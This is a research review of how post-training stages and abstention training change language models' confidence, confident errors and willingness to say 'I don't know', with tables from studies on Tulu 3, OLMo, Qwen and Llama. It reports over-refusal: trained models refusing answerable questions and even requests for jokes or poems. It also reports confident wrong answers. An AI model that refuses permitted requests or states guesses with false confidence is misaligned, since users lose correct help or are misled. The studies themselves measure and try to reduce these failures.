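Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, show that the effect of a training method can depend on when researchers measure confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a larger model guided the smaller one's own solutions token by token. They first measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were before it began to reason. This measure separated problems the model went on to solve from those it didn't with an average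 AUROC of 0.59 for the original model, 0.53 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.32 after reinforcement learning and 0.64 after distillation.

An AUROC of 0.32 means that the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. But its confidence was useful once it had finished reasoning. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and kept only the most confident tenth before taking a majority vote. This raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the accuracy of the other two trained models by about 5 points. Because these are mathematics problems, the results are little evidence about how models handle names, but it is hard to claim from them that any one method simply improves or damages confidence.

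### Confident errors across Tulu 3's stages

The Tulu 3 models are unusually well documented. Their developers started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training with DPO, and after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the prompts for the last stage came from two sets of math problems and a set of tasks with checkable instructions.

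Huang and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter checkpoints the same 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
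| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

After post-training, the models made more than thirteen times as many confident errors, but they were also confident about many more right answers. A program that accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.95 would accept 7% of the base model's answers, and 4% of those would be wrong. It would accept 28% of the final model's answers, and 13% of those would be wrong. A stricter cut-off for the final model might restore some of the lost reliability, so these counts don't show how much worse its probabilities are at ranking answers.

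The rise in confident errors began with supervised fine-tuning, even though its penalty rewards honest probabilities. This is possibly because the penalty encourages calibration only on text like the training examples, in which a knowledgeable writer usually gives the answer plainly. The final stage added another 231 confident errors on factual questions, although its prompts were about mathematics and following instructions.

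Preference training doesn't seem to remove the information needed to catch confident wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate these from confident right answers. A probe near the end of Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.81 before ten passes of preference training and 0.80 after. By contrast, checking whether sampled answers agreed was almost useless for catching these errors in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, with an AUROC of 0.54. At an ordinary sampling temperature, the model repeated its wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

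When Mistral-7B made a confident error, the first token of the right answer also tended to rank lower if the subject was more obscure. Its median rank among all possible next tokens was 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, where the subjects are more obscure. The right answer on PopQA was therefore usually not a close rival to the one the model gave.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format, but their results don't support this for every model. The base version of Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors, while the instruction-tuned version made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it, so the changed weights account for about half of the increase. The same calculation gives about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. The format mattered far less in the multiple-choice tests of Sanz-Guerrero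 and colleagues, perhaps because the answers were single letters, and a chat format can't change their wording or length as it can with written answers.

The study's figures also differ between tables. The Llama 3.1 base model makes 23, 38 or 63 confident errors depending on the table, and Mistral-7B's accuracy falls after post-training in one table but rises in another. Confident errors increase after post-training in all of these tables, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

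### Four recipes, three stages

Moon compared stages more carefully, using 12 checkpoints from four open training recipes: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. For each recipe, Moon tested a checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning, one from after preference training and the final release. The test had 1,000 short questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The PopQA half had 50 questions from each tenth of that dataset's popularity range. Another 500 questions were multiple-choice.

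Each table cell gives the three stages in order. Overconfidence is the average probability the model assigns to its chosen multiple-choice option minus its accuracy, in percentage points. The next column gives the share of short questions the model declined when told to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. P(True) separates right from wrong answers to the short questions.

| Recipe | Overconfidence | Declined | AUROC of P(True) |
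|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 18, 26, 27 | 48%, 70%, 70% | 0.74, 0.76, 0.81 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10, 24, 27 | 3%, 3%, 5% | 0.70, 0.68, 0.66 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 19, 25, 27 | 5%, 6%, 5% | 0.70, 0.74, 0.75 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 16, 25, 23 | 7%, 12%, 10% | 0.82, 0.80, 0.83 |

Overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 points between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, while accuracy hardly changed. When Moon fitted a separate temperature to each checkpoint, the rise in calibration error almost disappeared. It then changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points from one stage to the next, depending on the recipe. The multiple-choice probabilities also ranked answers about as well as before, with AUROC changing by no more than 0.016. This closely matches the 2022 finding and is the best evidence here that preference training mostly exaggerates probabilities while keeping their order.

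Abstention, by contrast, varied far more between recipes than between stages, and only OLMo 3 showed a large change. Preference training also improved OLMo 3's score under the threshold rule, but that doesn't prove the model became better at choosing which questions to decline, because at a threshold of 75%, a model that is right less than 75% of the time can raise its score by declining questions at random.

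### Naming the reply and stating the threshold

Moon's main experiment tested Kalai and colleagues' rule that a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. On half of the short questions, Moon varied the threshold and sometimes added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints.

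| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, naming the reply raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and 5.5 points without it. Other changes in wording also mattered more than the threshold. For example, permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55% abstention.

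The model already declined 93% of questions, so its abstention had little room to rise. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Four of them declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the added line, and their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds, so a lack of room can't explain the whole result.

Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, the final OLMo 3 model reversed itself on 40% of questions, compared with an average of 13.5% across checkpoints. For example, it declined to answer a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. A model with a fixed estimate of its own accuracy would never do this.

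When Moon named the reply, the models declined selectively. At the 75% threshold, they answered only 9% of questions and got 84% of those right, compared with 47% when Moon made them answer everything. But these figures imply that they declined roughly five in six of the questions they could have answered correctly. They chose which questions to answer about as well as a ranking by P(True) would have, so their main problem at lower thresholds was answering far too few.

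Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was right, so it didn't have to estimate this itself, and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means a sharp switch at the stated threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The score rose slightly from stage to stage in all four recipes, but only to 0.09 at most. Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, yet its abstention on real questions still barely followed the threshold. Even a model that recognizes an obscure entity may therefore fail to apply a rule it is given.

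A program can apply the threshold instead, by converting P(True) into a probability of being right and accepting only answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program accepted 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right, a clear improvement on the models' own decisions. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the program accepted too many wrong answers, and at a threshold of 75% it did worse than declining everything. In the reverse case, it declined too often. The two sets differ in topic and difficulty as well as popularity, so obscurity may be only part of the reason. Still, a developer who sets a threshold using questions about familiar subjects can't assume that it will work for obscure ones.

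### Unanswerable questions and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention on a different kind of problem. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One concerns the right dose of a drug for a dog whose weight the user doesn't give. Others rest on false premises, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

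After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, Tulu 3 checkpoints generally abstained more often on these questions than the base model did. On questions that lacked necessary context, however, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The final reinforcement learning stage then reduced abstention overall. The researchers suggest that rewarding clear-cut correct answers discourages a model from treating questions as unanswerable.

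The effect was larger in models trained specifically to reason. A version of DeepSeek-R1 and a model called s1.1 abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary instruction-tuned models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions with missing information. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty while reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

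Preference training of Tulu 3 more than doubled the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted, but it also increased abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, so one measure can't stand in for another. A model can learn to object to a false premise while becoming more confident about a player's birthplace. It can detect from the question that a weight is missing, but the wording of "In what city was he born?" doesn't show whether the model has learned the answer.

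### What changes along with the training stage

A comparison between checkpoints measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. Each post-training stage usually changes the examples, the objective and the style of reply. Each stage also builds on the previous one, so the effect of preference training may depend on the supervised fine-tuning before it. Training the same starting model with several methods on the same data separates some of these effects, but the two studies here that did so started with models that had already been post-trained.

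Changes in style can look like changes in confidence. In another series of models, Huang and colleagues counted 186 confident errors for the Mistral-7B base model, 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after preference training, using a cut-off of 0.95 for average token probability. The fine-tuned model wrote full sentences, whose optional words lowered its average token probability and so its count of confident errors. With a cut-off of 0.80, it made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

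Abstention rates can also be misleading in this comparison. Moon recorded an abstention rate of about 72% for a SmolLM3 checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning. Nearly all of the checkpoint's replies hit the length limit, and the grader counted many of them as abstentions because they never reached an answer. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 10% or less, mostly by teaching the model to finish its replies.

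The four recipes aren't independent either. Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 were developed with almost identical post-training methods, and all four recipes draw their preference data from just two sources. These studies include no successive checkpoints from current leading commercial models, because the developers of those models don't release them.

### The gap between popular and obscure entities

None of these studies shows whether post-training changes the difference in how often models abstain on popular and obscure entities. Huang and colleagues come closest by comparing confident errors at different levels of page views. But they measured answer probability, compared only the start and end of post-training, and did not report how often each version abstained at each level of popularity.

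A rise in overall abstention doesn't show that a model has become better at recognizing obscure entities, since it may have become more cautious about famous and obscure ones alike. Moon's data could provide a first answer. The PopQA questions are spread evenly across ten levels of popularity. The paper gives no abstention rates by level, but they could be calculated from the checkpoints' replies, which Moon has released. OLMo 3 would be the most informative recipe to examine because its abstention under the 75% rule rose from 48% to 70% with preference training. The other models declined so few questions without the added line that any gap between famous and obscure entities would be hard to measure. With only 50 questions per level, the analysis could detect a large change in selectivity but would probably miss a small one.

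## Training experiments on when to say "I don't know"

Researchers can find out which change taught a model to guess about an obscure footballer by training the same model several times and changing only the examples or the reward. They can't find this out by comparing successive checkpoints. The training experiments show that making a model decline questions about unfamiliar subjects is fairly easy, but doing so without making it decline questions it could have answered is much harder.

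### Training on unfamiliar facts

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning often contain facts that the base model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested how such examples affect a model's existing knowledge in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a base version of Google's PaLM 2 each question with ten different sets of worked examples, then sorted the questions by the model's answers.

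| Category | How the model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Its most likely answer was always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Its most likely answer was sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | It was right only when answers were sampled at random | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
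| Unknown | It was never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they had done little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

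accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

By this formula, a model that has learned a training set of only known facts gets about 44% of test questions right, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts gets about 29%.

Training on unknown facts also harmed answers about familiar subjects. A model trained only on unknown facts got 96% of the highly known test questions right at the best stopping point, but 56% after 50 passes. Removing the unknown facts from mixed training sets prevented most of this kind of loss. The model had no option to abstain in these tests, and the researchers did not divide the results by popularity.

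### The blind guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with an intelligent "blind guess" learned during training. A model can reduce its penalty on unfamiliar training examples without learning the facts, by learning which answers such examples usually have. For example, if it can't connect obscure players' names with cities, it can still learn how often each city is the answer.

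They tested this by training two versions of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In the first version's training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, they were always B or C. Both models favored the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four options, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

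The same idea suggests how to teach models to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained three models on trivia questions. The first, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as familiarity fell. The third was trained with just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to random questions, and how often it abstained did not vary with familiarity.

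The number of "I don't know" examples therefore matters less than whether they use questions that the model being trained can't answer. This fits the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues, which suggest that post-training links a response to a familiarity signal the base model already has. It also implies that examples chosen for one model could teach a more knowledgeable model to decline questions it can answer.

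### Less attention to the name

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, November 2025) looked inside models for the cause of the damage. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the biographies of 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions, holding out some of the known people for testing.

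When all the fine-tuning questions were about known people, the model got 55% of the birth years in the test right. When only the birth-year questions were about unknown people, it got 25%, although it had learned the test biographies equally well. Accuracy on the other three attributes hardly changed. The result was similar when only the questions about any one of the other attributes were about unknown people instead.

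Dang and colleagues found that models trained on more unknown facts paid less attention to the person's name when answering. This makes sense because an unknown name doesn't help the model predict the answer during training, so the model relies more on the rest of the question, which is worded the same way for everyone. The damage also spread to other tasks, mainly through similar wording. Performance dropped by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

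Attention to the name is probably not the whole explanation. When the researchers penalized changes in the model's attention during training, accuracy recovered substantially on the affected attribute and on a separate set of Wikidata questions, even though attention to the name fell even further on the Wikidata questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) offers another explanation, which Becker and colleagues summarize as forgetting, where learning new facts interferes with facts the model has already stored.

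The order and mix of examples also matter. A small number of unknown facts did more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type. For example, a training set whose only birthplace questions concern obscure players could be especially damaging. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts first and used known facts for the last 20% of the examples, it was nearly as accurate as a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy was lower when the same examples were shuffled.

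### R-Tuning and knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model much as Kang and colleagues trained their second trivia model. It first tests which training questions the model can answer. It then adds an expression of uncertainty to the answers for the questions the model can't answer, and fine-tunes the model on the resulting data.

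*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces this division into known and unknown with a score. The method, called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, samples five answers to each training question. The score is the share that are right, and it determines how much the example counts in training:

weight = (5 × score + 1) ÷ 6

A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. If the score is zero, the training answer is the true answer followed by a special marker meaning "I don't know", so the trained model still answers when it is unsure but marks the answer as doubtful.

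The study compared the two methods on Llama 3.2 3B, using the same marker for both. The AUROC is calculated from the two rates.

| Questions | Method | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | R-Tuning | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |
| General | Knowledge-weighted | 56% | 11% | 0.72 |
| Medicine | R-Tuning | 90% | 75% | 0.57 |
| Medicine | Knowledge-weighted | 51% | 22% | 0.65 |
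| Science | R-Tuning | 74% | 44% | 0.65 |
| Science | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 4% | 0.59 |

Knowledge weighting mainly made the model mark fewer answers as doubtful. It marked far fewer right answers, but it also left many more of its errors unmarked. Its marking was clearly more selective on medicine, about equally selective on general questions and less selective on science.

The model was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. It marked 67% of its answers to the UnknownBench questions about invented concepts, but also 50% of its answers to the matching questions about real concepts. R-Tuning marked 100% and 94%, respectively. Some of the marks on real questions were justified, since a model this small gets many of those questions wrong. The study did not report results by popularity.

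The model would answer fewer questions correctly if it declined to answer instead of adding a marker. In a version trained to reply with the marker alone, the share of general questions answered correctly fell from 30% to 21%, and the share of science questions fell from 63% to 53%.

### Removing what the model can't recall

In an August 2026 study, Becker and colleagues applied the same principle to ordinary chatbot training data, where one answer may contain dozens of claims. Their most effective method, Recall Rewrite, splits each example answer into claims and tests the base model with several questions about each. If the base model can't recall a claim consistently, another model rewrites the answer without it. If too little is left, the answer becomes a refusal, as happened with 302 of 3,467 example answers.

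Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on the original and rewritten answers, then asked for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 other entities, such as drugs and software. On the biographies, ordinary fine-tuning produced four refusals, and evidence supported 36% of the claims. Recall Rewrite produced 252 refusals, and evidence supported 56% of the remaining claims. The number of supported claims fell by about half, so users would get fewer errors but lose much of the correct information.

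Most of the 252 refused biographies were of people the ordinary model described inaccurately. It had answered 248 of these requests, and in 224 of its answers fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer. Only one refusal, on the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, replaced a biography that the ordinary model had gotten mostly right. Refusals on the other entities were rarer, but eight of the 55 replaced mostly correct descriptions, including one of the drug Lovenox in which all 21 claims were supported. The study did not sort subjects by page views, but these comparisons suggest that Recall Rewrite mostly declined obscure subjects and sometimes declined well-known ones.

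Recall Rewrite looked less selective on UnknownBench. The table gives refusal rates, with those for answerable questions calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Questions | Training | Unanswerable refused | Answerable refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concepts | Ordinary | 44% | 12% | 0.66 |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66% | 27% | 0.70 |
| Real questions with an invented noun | Ordinary | 51% | 24% | 0.63 |
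| Real questions with an invented noun | Recall Rewrite | 79% | 47% | 0.66 |
| False premises | Ordinary | 57% | 12% | 0.73 |
| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 64% | 23% | 0.71 |

Recall Rewrite identified more unanswerable questions than any other method tested, but it also wrongly refused more answerable ones. The small changes in AUROC suggest that it mainly made the model more likely to refuse in general.

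Some refusals were unrelated to missing knowledge. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and many of those 30 were requests for jokes, poems or riddles. Its training data contained similar mistakes, such as a refusal to tell a joke. In seven training examples, the rewriting model had substituted a refusal even though there was no claim to remove.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the same 302 refusals. When all the factual claims were known, the trained model refused 214 of the 500 biographies. When half were unknown, it refused 13. Examples of refusal therefore had little effect when other examples taught the model to state things it didn't know. The answers also differed somewhat in length, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

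In the same tests, the official OLMo 3 7B model refused to write 9 biographies after supervised fine-tuning and 200 after preference training, while its refusals on the other entities rose only from 7 to 25. After supervised fine-tuning, 31% of its claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 78% for the other entities. Preference training therefore raised refusals more for the entities the model knew less about, although the two sets of prompts also differed in wording.

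### How far refusal spreads

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (October 2025) tested whether a model that learns to refuse one kind of error will also refuse another. It used the two kinds described earlier, unassociated errors, which are guesses unconnected with the subject, and associated errors, such as naming Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 2,000 questions. It had answered 1,000 of them with unassociated errors, which the researchers replaced with refusals, and the other 1,000 correctly, and they kept those answers. On new questions, the fine-tuned model refused 82% of those it had answered with unassociated errors before fine-tuning, 28% of those it had answered with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

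The last two figures are almost equal, so this training did not teach the model to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. A model trained on associated errors instead refused only 33% of new questions of the same kind and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated errors. This is probably because associated errors resemble correct recall inside the model, so there is no consistent pattern it can learn to link to refusal.

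These rates can be combined with the mix of errors that the study found at each level of popularity. If the refusal rates are the same at every level of popularity, training on unassociated errors would have roughly these effects on 100 questions:

| | Least viewed subjects | Most viewed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before training | 5 | 52 |
| Unassociated errors before training | 94 | 34 |
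| Associated errors before training | 1 | 14 |
| Questions refused after training | 79 | 47 |
| Right answers remaining | 4 | 37 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 18 | 16 |

On obscure subjects, refusal training removes most of the errors and almost no right answers, because the model had few right answers to lose. Most of the answers it still gives are wrong. On popular subjects, the training removes 32 wrong answers but also 15 right ones, and about 10 of the 16 remaining errors are associated ones. A developer who tested this training only on obscure names would see most of the benefit but miss nearly all of the lost right answers.

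The experiment used only 200 test questions of each kind, and a larger model would make a different mix of errors.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to label in advance which questions a model can't answer. The model tries each question, and the reward determines which replies become more likely. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used this reward:

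- **Correct answer:** 1 − t
- **Wrong answer:** −t
- **"I don't know":** 0

Here t is a confidence threshold. This rule rescales the one from Kalai and colleagues, so the model should still answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

Suppose the model samples eight replies to a question about an obscure goalkeeper's birthplace. One is right by luck, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". In the method Terven and colleagues used, the training signal for each reply is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. A positive signal makes the reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

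| Reply | Right-or-wrong reward | Signal | Reward at t = 0.85 | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1 reply) | 1 | +1.00 | 0.15 | +0.76 |
| Wrong (5 replies) | 0 | −0.14 | −0.85 | −0.39 |
| "I don't know" (2 replies) | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | +0.59 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer, while training with the threshold reward encourages it. But if all eight replies had been answers, the two rewards would have given identical training signals, because the threshold reward would have been lower by the same 0.85 for every reply. So if a model never abstains, the penalty does not train it to do so.

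In an early experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" scored zero, the model abstained more, and abstaining is the best policy whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. In an earlier phase of their project, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with each kind of reward. Scored under the threshold rule, the model averaged 0.034 points per trivia question after training with a threshold reward and −0.133 after a right-or-wrong reward.

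### Abstain-R1

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to say "I don't know" and explain what information is missing. Their unanswerable questions lack a necessary detail, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. In one, the model must find x² + y, but y is not defined.

After supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning with different rewards for unanswerable and answerable questions, plus a point for following the required format. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point with a correct explanation, and any other response earned 0. On an answerable question, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and "I don't know" lost 1 point.

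On the main test, the model's refusal rate rose from 9% to 68% for unanswerable questions, but only from 19% to 20% for answerable ones. Without the −1 penalty, it refused 82% of unanswerable questions but also 36% of answerable ones. The AUROC was about the same with and without the penalty (0.74 and 0.73), so the penalty seems to have made the model abstain less often without much changing how well it chose when to abstain.

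This reward could encourage the model to guess about obscure entities. A question about a reserve goalkeeper's birthplace has a true answer, so it counts as answerable even if the model never learned the answer. The reward then scores "I don't know" below a wrong guess. Liang and colleagues did not study how the model treats obscure entities.

### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues did train on factual questions. They compared four kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B with a simpler approach, in which the original model always generates an answer and a second component controls whether it is shown. One version of that component converted the original model's P(True) into a probability that the answer was right. The other was a selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added weights, trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers labeled right or wrong. The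 table averages results on 2,000 TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

| System | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 28% | 22% | 0.009 |
| Original model with calibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | 0.024 |
| Original model with trained selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 |
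| Always declining | 0% | None | 0 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but none of the four variants scored as well as the calibrated P(True). Comparisons between the variants were inconclusive because the differences changed direction between training runs. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold did not clearly help. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points with that reward and 2.2 with a fixed one. Each run used only 504 questions, so these results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning.

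The selector answered more questions than the calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors because it ranked answers better (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78). The original model had proposed correct answers to at least 46% of the questions, but the selector showed correct answers to only about 26%, so it withheld at least two in five of them. Some loss is unavoidable at such strict thresholds.

The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. It scored better than the calibrated P(True) (−0.012 against −0.031), but worse than always declining. Some of its apparent errors were correct answers in an unexpected wording, but its score was still slightly below zero after the researchers corrected a sample of the grades. They did not divide either set of questions by popularity, so it is unclear whether the selector performed worse on obscure subjects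 or just on a new kind of question.
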